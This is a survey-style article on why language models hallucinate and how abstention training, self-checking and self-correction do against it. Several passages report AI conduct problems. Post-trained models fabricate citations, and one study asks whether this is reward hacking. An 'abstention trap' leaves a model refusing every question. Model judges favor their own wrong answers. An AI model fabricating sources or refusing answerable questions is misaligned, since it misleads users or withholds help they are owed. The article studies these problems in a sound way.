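Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no change to training or grading could completely stop models from making facts up. They define a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function f that a computer could calculate. In this world, a model hallucinates if it still gets at least one question wrong no matter how many examples of f it has trained on.

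Their proof uses diagonalization, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List the models in some family, at every stage of their training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on.
2. List all possible questions in the same way.
3. Define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on down the list.

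Every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question is chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. The argument also works for a single model, since its successive stages of training form a list. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating.

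So for every model there is some possible truth that it fails to match, but the proof constructs that truth from the model's own answers. It does not show that any model must fail on birthdays or drug doses, and it gives no error rate. A model can get infinitely many questions wrong even if they are a negligible share of the ones people ask, as Suzuki and three colleagues argue in a reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). They note that another inevitability proof, based on the halting problem, is also essentially a diagonal argument. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) instead reaches its conclusion by assuming an open world that no training set can cover.

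The theory does have some practical consequences for very long computations. The number of n-letter strings from a two-letter alphabet doubles with each extra letter, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than that must eventually fail to list them all. Xu and colleagues state that their main theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about f, the function that defines the correct answers, from elsewhere, such as a database or search engine.

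The two theories are compatible, although they seem to conflict over abstention. No model can be right about everything, but a model can avoid saying anything false if it leaves enough questions unanswered. OpenAI lists "hallucinations are inevitable" among common misconceptions, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Xu and colleagues define "I don't know" as a wrong answer whenever f gives a different one. In a side note they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that once it answers a question from outside its training data, there is some possible world in which the answer is false. That is true, but it is equally true of a person who answers any question without having been told the answer.

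A model can avoid some false answers by declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. For every 100 questions, users of the newer model would receive 49 fewer false answers and two fewer correct ones. That seems a very good trade, although a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher. The newer model was still wrong more often than right when it did answer. The two models also differ in many ways other than their willingness to guess, so the figures don't show what a change in grading would achieve by itself.

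### Is the grading really to blame?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has to keep producing text and has no mechanism for withholding an answer. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in the training text, not whether a statement is true. Changing the rewards can therefore make false statements less frequent but cannot remove their cause. As evidence they cite their own Licensing Oracle, a program outside the model that checks claims against a structured body of facts and makes the model abstain when a claim fails. In their experiments it stopped every false answer.

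The first step of this argument is weak, because "I don't know" is also text and a model can learn to produce it. Researchers can test whether a model has any usable signal about when to do so. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a model's internal probabilities and the confidence it states in words both help to predict when it will abstain. Stated confidence was off by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, but a correction fitted on other questions cut the gap to about 3 points or less. The oracle's success is a good reason to check claims against a database where a suitable one exists, but it does not show how much models could improve with better rewards and no database. Ackermann and Emanuilov are still right that no reward gives a model access to a fact it never received.

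Another weakness of the incentive account is that OpenAI's researchers show that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, but not that the tests caused the guessing. Testing this requires separating a model's incentive to invent an answer from its inability to recall the right one. Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate them in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, using twelve open models from three families, each family at four stages from next-word prediction to finished assistant. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, science and medicine. A third asked about well-known works, a third asked about obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation.

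Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where a model is unlikely to have memorized the citation and the honest answer would be that it can't give one. Fabrication on questions about those works rose from 4.8% of answers to 56.7%, but it rose about as steeply for well-known works, so the prediction failed. The starting figure is low partly because a model can't fabricate a citation when it doesn't give one, and one of the base models gave a citation in only 5% of its answers before post-training, compared with 76% afterward.

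A comparison that changed only the prompt is more informative. When Naboulsi asked post-trained models for at least two citations, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74%. The share was 28 points lower when the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, so length alone does not explain the increase. The models may have learned that answers with many references earn higher ratings, or they may have been following the instruction. Naboulsi's verdict on the role of training is "possibly, but not proven", because a proof would require changing the reward during training.

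### Training that rewards abstention

Several groups have changed the training reward, though for questions with a single short answer and not for citations. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi and colleagues first tried telling leading models about the penalty for errors. Even with a penalty of 100 points per error, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time across the tests and got more than 10% of answers wrong. Announcing a penalty, as OpenAI proposes, therefore achieves little unless developers also train for it. Mohamadi and colleagues then trained models with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer, but each penalty size required a separate model.

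A single model that follows whatever confidence target the user states would be more convenient. Wu and colleagues tried to train one, but it hallucinated about as often at every target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a detail of the training algorithm. For each question, the algorithm samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. Their rewards differ by one point if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and by nine points if it is 9. After the division, wrong answers get −1 and abstentions get +1 in both cases, so the rewards no longer reflect the size of the penalty. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the model received almost no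 information about the target.

He and colleagues, who work mainly at ByteDance, removed the division. They also scaled down the rewards at high targets as training went on, to keep the largest penalties from making it unstable. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 30,000 questions and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The models trained with older methods hardly changed.

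These averages allow a rough estimate of the price:

| Stated target | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 55% | about 26% | about 19% |
| 90% | about 41% | about 10% | about 49% |

With the stricter target, the model gave 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 14 fewer right ones, so almost half of the answers it withheld would have been right. This is a far worse tradeoff than on SimpleQA, where o4-mini's extra guesses were nearly all wrong. It may still be worthwhile for medical questions, but many users would find such a model irritating.

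Rewarding abstention can also lead a model to abstain on everything. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the reward directly controls the balance between accuracy and hallucination. But *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstention always gets the higher reward. The model soon abstains on every question, all the rewards in a group become equal, and learning stops before the model has found the right answers it could have given. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses a similar collapse and proposes a fix.

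*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to avoid the trap in models that search the web. It estimates how often the model gets each training question right, then sets the basic reward for abstaining at one minus that probability. The model earns 0.2 for abstaining on a question it gets right 80% of the time, and 0.9 on one it gets right 10% of the time. The reward falls if the model abstains on too many questions in a batch.

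### Teaching a model new facts

Developers can add missing facts to a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, but this can make it hallucinate more. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by varying how many of the examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than those consistent with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate increased in proportion.

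The finding has held up. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) repeated the experiment and added a control. The researchers tested the model on facts it already knew and that they had kept out of the fine-tuning data. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they left the new facts out, accuracy stayed level, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that training a model on new people rapidly degraded what it had learned about earlier ones, and that mixing the old facts back in helped only partly.

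These errors are on questions the model used to answer correctly, unlike a guess at a birthday it never saw. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), earlier studies mainly used questions that the model had to answer without documents, and mixed different types of knowledge in training. The effect is well established in that setting, but its size in a large commercial model is unknown.

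### Which causes have a remedy?

Some causes of false statements have remedies with modest drawbacks. In May 2025 DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", a word that such models receive in chunks like D/EEP/SEE/K. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the letters and found the one D, but this took much more computation. Post-training also removes many popular misconceptions that a model has copied from its training text, if someone involved recognizes them as false. Developers can avoid the damage caused by fine-tuning on new facts if they fine-tune only on facts the model already has. They must then supply the new facts in documents with each question.

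The remedies for errors about rare facts are only partial. More training text will include some of the missing birthdays, but never all of them, and a search helps only if the model can find the answer. When neither supplies the fact, the model has to abstain. Training can make it abstain more often, but it will then also withhold some correct answers. Because the harm of an error varies from one use to another, it makes sense to let users state how much risk of error they will accept.

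No method yet makes a model abstain on exactly the questions it would get wrong. The calculation behind confidence targets assumes that a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. If it did, at least 90% of the answers given under a 90% target would be right. For He and colleagues' model, the figure was 81%. A larger penalty for wrong answers would make the model more cautious, but it would have to get better at telling its true answers from its false ones to withhold fewer right answers.

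## Can a model tell which of its own claims are false?

Self-checking and abstention both depend on a signal that distinguishes false claims from true ones. Without outside evidence, that signal has to come from the model itself.

Researchers have tried asking the model how likely its answer is to be true, repeating the question to see whether the answer changes, and reading the model's internal activations. They usually score these methods by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. At 0.8, the wrong answer outranks the right one in a fifth of pairs.

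### Asking whether the answer is true

The most direct method comes from Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They recorded the probability the model gave to "(A)", which they call P(True).

When asked in this bare form, the model gave most of its answers a P(True) near 50%, which is of little use. Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt mainly improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before it judged one of them also helped. For example, when judging whether Monroe was the third US president, the model could compare that answer with its other four attempts, which might be Jefferson twice and Adams and Washington once each. Seeing these attempts helped more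 with short factual answers than with computer programs and worked mathematics. With these additions, the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general.

In another, less encouraging experiment, they replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and the largest model chose the new option too rarely. It could rank several candidates fairly well but was bad at detecting when all of them were wrong. A checker faces a similar problem with a false claim, because it has to reject the claim without being shown a better one.

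### Asking the question again

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tests whether a model repeats its claims when given the same prompt again. If a fact was common in the training text, the model should state it in every answer, while guesses should differ from one answer to the next. The researchers had GPT-3 write a passage about a person, then 20 more from the same prompt. They asked a model whether each new passage supported each sentence in the original. A sentence's score was the share of "no" answers.

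The test of SelfCheckGPT used 1,908 sentences that people had labeled, 73% of which contained something false. On a measure that combines how many sentences a method finds with how many of its flags are right, SelfCheckGPT scored 93 out of 100 at finding the false sentences, compared with 73 for flagging at random. At finding the accurate sentences it scored 67, compared with 27 for random choice. Comparing the sentences with the opening of the person's real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 passages raised the score for accurate sentences from 67 to 73, so in this test repetition provided most of the benefit of a reference text. The gap was wider for finding entirely wrong sentences in passages that were not wholly invented (53 with repetition and 65 with Wikipedia).

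Repeated answers can differ in wording without differing in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping the answers before measuring their spread. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges. The spread is the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

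where p is a group's share of the answers. Their paper has the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a mutated protein called KRAS G12C. Asked for the target, a model sometimes says G12C and sometimes G12D, which is wrong. Suppose it answers ten times, in ten different wordings:

| What the ten answers mean | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All say G12C | 0 |
| Six say G12C, three say G12D, one names another protein | 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 |
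| Each names a different protein | 2.30 |
| All say G12D | 0 |

A method that compared wordings would give 2.30 in every row. Semantic entropy sensibly separates the top three rows but doesn't distinguish the first row from the last.

The score also belongs to the question, not to a particular answer. In the second row, the user gets the same warning whether the answer on the screen is the right one or not. (The table uses the simpler, "discrete" version, which counts answers. The standard version weights them by the model's own probabilities.)

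Across 30 combinations of question sets and open models such as LLaMA 2, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy computed on wordings. P(True) improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller for the best models. Farquhar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 150 claims from biographies it had written. For each claim, a model wrote questions to which the claim would be the answer, and GPT-4 answered them afresh. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, which is close to what Lee and colleagues did in their demonstrations. The method takes roughly ten times as much computing as a plain answer, according to OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the same Oxford group.

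### Reading the activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To build a probe, researchers collect answers that they know to be right or wrong, record the activations at the end of each answer, and train a small classifier to predict from them whether an answer is right. Once trained, the probe doesn't need the model to answer the same question several times. But building and using it requires labeled examples and access to the model's internals, which users of ChatGPT don't have. The probe may also learn features of its training questions instead of general signs of error. In Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, a simple probe averaged 0.687 and did worse on kinds of questions it had not been trained on.

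Probes have improved since. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from the activations without drawing samples, and others designed for long answers. Combining signals can also help. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored 0.595 and stand-ins for SelfCheckGPT scored 0.579, both only slightly better than chance, while a detector that combined 31 features scored 0.825. The large drop from 0.790 to 0.595 for much the same method may reflect differences between the tests, because the method's score depends heavily on which kinds of errors a test contains.

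### Errors that never change

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024). A model that wrongly answered G12D ten times would get the same low entropy score as one that repeated the correct answer.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) measured how much this matters. They had four open models answer trivia and science questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 answers meant the same as the original, and as inconsistent otherwise. They then tested how well each signal separated each kind of error from right answers. The ranges below cover the four models and both question sets.

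| Signal | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result in the first row is nearly true by definition. An error that never varies has an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers do vary, so the method can rank the errors as more reliable than correct answers. The other rows are more informative, because neither P(True) nor the probe measures whether answers repeat, yet both did worse on the repeated errors. This suggests that such errors resemble correct answers inside the model as well as in its output, though not completely, since the probe still did clearly better than chance.

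Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. If this pattern holds for today's much larger models, a growing share of the remaining errors will be repeated ones, which self-checks are worst at finding.

Random and persistent errors can look identical to a user. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked two versions of Llama 3 how to treat a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, shuffling the answer options. One version's answer changed with the order, while the other always chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. Across 16 models, errors were mostly persistent on a test of popular misconceptions and mostly random on a medical test. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing detectors measure consistency rather than correctness,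 which would explain why a detector can do well on one benchmark and badly on another.

Stronger models have the same weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed sets of 50 answers that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models gave to difficult graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and its usual answer was wrong on 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall but repeated the same answer less often, so consistency was a better sign that its answer was right. An exploratory check on three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence.

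The 48% is probably too pessimistic for a model that reasons before it answers. When GPT-4.1 mini worked step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%. The questions are also much harder than most questions people ask chatbots. Still, accepting every answer on which the model agreed with itself would have meant accepting many wrong ones.

In a long answer, one false claim can also make the next look more certain. Once a model has written that someone attended a particular university, it predicts the graduation year from text that includes the university. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a run. The later ones were nearly four times as common as the first ones. The study tested small open models, with at most 8 billion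 weights, so the figures may not apply to a system like GPT-6 Astra. They are still a good reason to check each claim separately, without showing the checker the rest of the answer.

### Why a sum is easier to check than a date

Kadavath and colleagues found that as their models got larger, the models' ability to judge answers improved faster than their ability to produce them, which fits the common view that checking is easier than doing. In arithmetic, for example, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes a single multiplication. A model can also redo a calculation by another method, and two different mistakes will rarely give the same wrong number. In Ding's data, agreement between answers was generally a better guide to correctness on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number up to 999, than on science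 questions with four options.

When a model recalls a date from memory, there are no steps it can recheck, and asking it again only uses the same weights. The model may still be somewhat better at recognizing the right date in a list than at producing it, as the experiment with five attempts suggests.

A model can also compare a date with other facts. A patent dated ten years after the inventor's death must involve an error somewhere, and a model that has both dates in its weights can detect the contradiction. This check misses errors that contradict no other fact, such as a birthday that is wrong by three days.

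### Does a model favor its own text?

Kadavath and colleagues found that a model had more trouble judging its own answers than judging those of smaller models. A model writes a false answer because its weights make that answer likely, and it then judges the answer with the same weights. Its own errors are therefore the ones it rates as plausible, even if it has no bias toward its own answers. Starting a fresh session, as Lee and colleagues did, doesn't change this because the weights stay the same.

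Many studies have nevertheless reported that models rate their own writing above that of other models. Part of this preference is deserved, since a strong model's answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates deserved preference from bias by using questions with known answers. Models still favored their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they were bad at, but did so less when they reasoned at length before judging.

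Even this self-preference may be mostly uncertainty. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right will often pick the wrong one, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) estimates how often this happens by having models judge pairs that don't include their own answer. Across reproductions of four well-known studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance, though some bias remained. A fact-checker that passes a false claim does the same harm whether it does so out of ignorance or favoritism, but the remedies differ, because hiding who wrote the text would only fix favoritism.

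### Different models, same mistakes

A model from another company may miss the same errors, because the companies train on much of the same text and their models often go wrong in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies.

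The overlap can be larger in specialized subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

Tan and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time, Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error every time on only 9.6%. But Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues included the ones that Llama got right. Tan and colleagues' questions also had no list of options, so there were more possible wrong answers. A second model will therefore often lack a particular false belief of the first, but when it doesn't know the correct answer either,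 the two may well give the same wrong one.

Adding more models runs into diminishing returns quickly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

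When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together, so a panel's unanimity can be weak evidence that it is right. This was a reading test whose "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so the figure shouldn't be applied directly to facts.

### GPT-4 on other people's mistakes

Lee and colleagues said in 2023 that GPT-4 could be very good at catching mistakes in human work as well as its own. The 2024 MEDIQA-CORR competition offers a rough test. Its 17 teams built systems to decide whether a clinical note contained a medical error and, if so, which sentence was wrong. *EM_Mixers at MEDIQA-CORR 2024* (Rajwal, Agichtein and Sarker, 2024) describes an Emory University system based on GPT-4 Turbo. Its accuracy was 68% at detecting errors, which ranked fourth, and 64% at locating them, which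 ranked second.

GPT-4 had help in reaching those figures. Given only the note and seven examples, it scored 62.6% and 56.2% and raised many false alarms, so the team added a second stage. Whenever GPT-4 flagged a note, a program picked out the names of diseases and chemicals in the suspect sentence, fetched their Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4 look again. The system kept the flag only if both stages agreed. Because the second stage could only remove flags, the whole improvement came from dropping false alarms, not from catching errors GPT-4 had missed the first time.

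These results hardly count as "very good", so the 2023 claim about GPT-4 was too strong. GPT-4 was wrong about more than a third of the notes without the encyclopedia and nearly a third with it. Rajwal and colleagues did not test doctors, so the result doesn't show that doctors would have done better, and other teams got better results from their systems. GPT-4 Turbo is also three years old, and a current model would probably score higher because it has more medical facts in its weights, but the 2023 claim was about GPT-4.

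### What the flags are worth

How much harm false alarms do depends on how many claims are false to begin with. Two properties of a checker matter here. Its recall is the share of false claims it flags, and its specificity is the share of true claims it leaves alone. Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims of which 50 are false, and the checker has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
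|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 30% of the flagged claims are false, although the checker is right about nearly 90% of all claims. It is still useful because a person who reviews only the flagged claims reads 135 instead of 1,000 and finds 40 of the 50 errors. Of the claims that pass, 1.2% are false, compared with 5% of all claims.

The same checker becomes less useful as the model improves. At the 0.8% error rate OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 1,000 claims would contain 8 false ones. The checker would catch about 6 of them and also flag about 99 true claims, so a reviewer would go through 16 or 17 flags for each real error. A checker needs higher specificity as errors become rarer if its flags are to stay worth reading.

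A second check on the 865 claims that passed could catch 8 of the 10 remaining errors if its misses were independent of the first check's, though it would also flag about 86 more true claims. If further checks miss the same errors as the first, all 10 will remain no matter how many checks are run.

Most real pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the share of false claims that both checkers accept:

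p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each checker misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 20%, the share missed by both is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so 2 + 8ρ of the 50 false claims get through. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on simple true-or-false claims. With one type of probe, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the example, switching to a model from another family would reduce surviving errors from about 4.9 to 4.1.

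That is a small gain, and it is easily lost if the model from the other family is a worse checker. If the second checker instead comes from the same family, with a correlation of 0.36, but misses only 10% of false claims, the formula leaves about 3.2 errors. In the tests, mixing families changed the share of false claims that both models accepted by less than one percentage point, and with another type of probe the share rose slightly. A second checker's accuracy usually matters more than who made it.

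## Does asking a model to revise its answer make it truer?

A revision can replace a wrong answer with a right one, but it can also do the opposite. Suppose that a share p of a model's answers are right at first, and that a revision fixes a share f of the wrong ones and breaks a share b of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p) × f − p × b

Careless revision can do more harm to an accurate model's answers than to a poor one's, because there are more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to fix. If 80% of the answers are right at first, fixing 20% of the wrong ones adds 4 points and breaking 5% of the right ones subtracts 4, so accuracy stays the same. To improve on 80%, the model must fix wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it breaks right ones. To improve on 95%, it must fix them at more than 19 times that rate.

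### How self-correction seemed to work

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (March 2023) had models write an answer, criticize it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. They tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, including speeding up code and replying in a conversation. The gains were often large. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised conversational replies to its first ones about three-quarters of the time.

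None of the seven tasks tested knowledge of the world. The closest thing to a test of truth was a set of math problems, on which GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5's did not improve. The weak point was the criticism, since ChatGPT's feedback on its own math was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gains exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers for the model.

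Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer with no outside evidence and no hint that the answer was wrong. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review included in its prompt. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school math), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA (factual questions that combine several facts, which the models had to answer from memory).

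| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With an answer key to stop the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, math | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, facts | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, math | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, facts | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

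When the models revised their answers without the answer key, no score ended higher than it began. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 did no better. Some of GPT-4's losses amount to only a few questions, because Huang and colleagues tested it on just 200 questions from each of the first two sets and 100 from the third. GPT-3.5's drop on common sense is far too large to be chance. The wrong options in that test are often related to the question, and asking a model to look for problems can push it toward one of them. The wording of the request also mattered. After one review, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84.0% to 81.5% with one prompt and to 74.5% with another.

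The last column shows where earlier successes had come from. Two earlier studies had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the reviews once they matched. The model therefore couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one, so b is zero and any lucky fix counts as a gain. Someone guessing at random on a multiple-choice test would also score higher if allowed to try again after each wrong answer. This method also requires having the correct answers already, which makes the model unnecessary.

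Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in one of Self-Refine's tasks, which was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given words. In the original experiment, revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the feedback prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after.

Asking a model the same question several times can improve its accuracy more than having copies of it debate the answer. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated math problems over two rounds, they produced nine answers per problem and got 83.0% of the problems right. Asking the model nine times and taking the most common answer got 88.2% right.

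### Which tests are fair?

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys experiments on self-correction and sorts them by whether they are realistic and fair. A realistic experiment uses only information available in practice, which rules out answer keys. A fair one starts from the best answer the model could have given with the same resources. An experiment is therefore unfair if it waits until the revision stage to ask for a harmless reply or to let the model search the web, because it could have done either for the first answer.

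By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a model reliably corrected itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Models could usually improve an answer when they had reliable feedback, but they could not produce that feedback themselves. Kamoi and colleagues allowed exceptions for tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers to make 24.

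Most of this evidence concerns reasoning, and the 100 HotpotQA questions are too few to support conclusions about facts. The balance between fixes and breaks and the objection to answer keys also apply to facts. The exception for the Game of 24 doesn't apply to recalled facts, but a model can check the claims in a long factual answer one at a time, which Kamoi and colleagues also list among their exceptions.

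### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a method on this idea. The same model performs all four steps, with no search engine:

1. **Draft.** The model answers the user's question. Asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
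2. **Questions.** The model reads the draft and writes questions that test its claims, such as where Clinton was born.
3. **Independent answers.** The model answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft. It now places Clinton's birth in Chicago and Bloomberg's in Boston.
4. **Revision.** The model compares these answers with the draft and rewrites it. Clinton and Bloomberg disappear from the list.

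Step 3 uses separate prompts because a model is more likely to repeat a false claim from its draft if the draft is in the prompt when it answers the question meant to test that claim. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method with and without the draft in the prompt on Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. When the model listed people by profession and birthplace, 17% of the names in its drafts were right. After revision, 29% were right if the prompt for answering the questions had included the draft, and 36% if it hadn't.

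Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no ones when the model answered them separately. ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim, right or wrong, when asked to confirm it.

The method can work because a model sometimes has a fact in its weights that it fails to use in a long answer. Llama answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly, although only about 17% of the names on its lists were right. Saying where a named person was born is easier than thinking of people born in a given city, and the method uses the easier task to check answers to the harder one.

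The amount of correct information lost along with the errors depended on the task. On the lists, revision cut the average number of wrong names by about three-quarters, from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of correct names by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. Most of the names that remained were wrong.

The results on biographies were much better. There the model made an extra comparison of each answer with the draft before rewriting. The share of claims that an automatic fact-checker supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages gives a rough idea of what happened in each biography:

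| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | about 9.3 | about 7.3 |
| Revision | about 8.8 | about 3.5 |

The method halved the number of false claims and lost an average of half a true one, which is a very good result for a self-check. On factual questions with several short answers, it even raised the share of correct answers the model found from 38% to 46%.

Revision helped partly because 83% of the names Llama 65B listed were wrong, which left few true ones to delete. If it removed true and false names at the same rates from a list that was 90% right, it would delete about four true names for every false one. A better model would presumably delete fewer true names, but we can't assume the early results would apply to it.

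The method also can't supply facts that the weights lack. On very rare facts, a system with web search still did better.

### Training a model to probe its own answer

Chain-of-Verification needs several prompts for every answer. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) tried instead to train the model to check its own answers, using a method called VeriFY. The trained model answers a question, asks itself a related question and answers that, then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question are consistent, it gives its answer, and otherwise it abstains.

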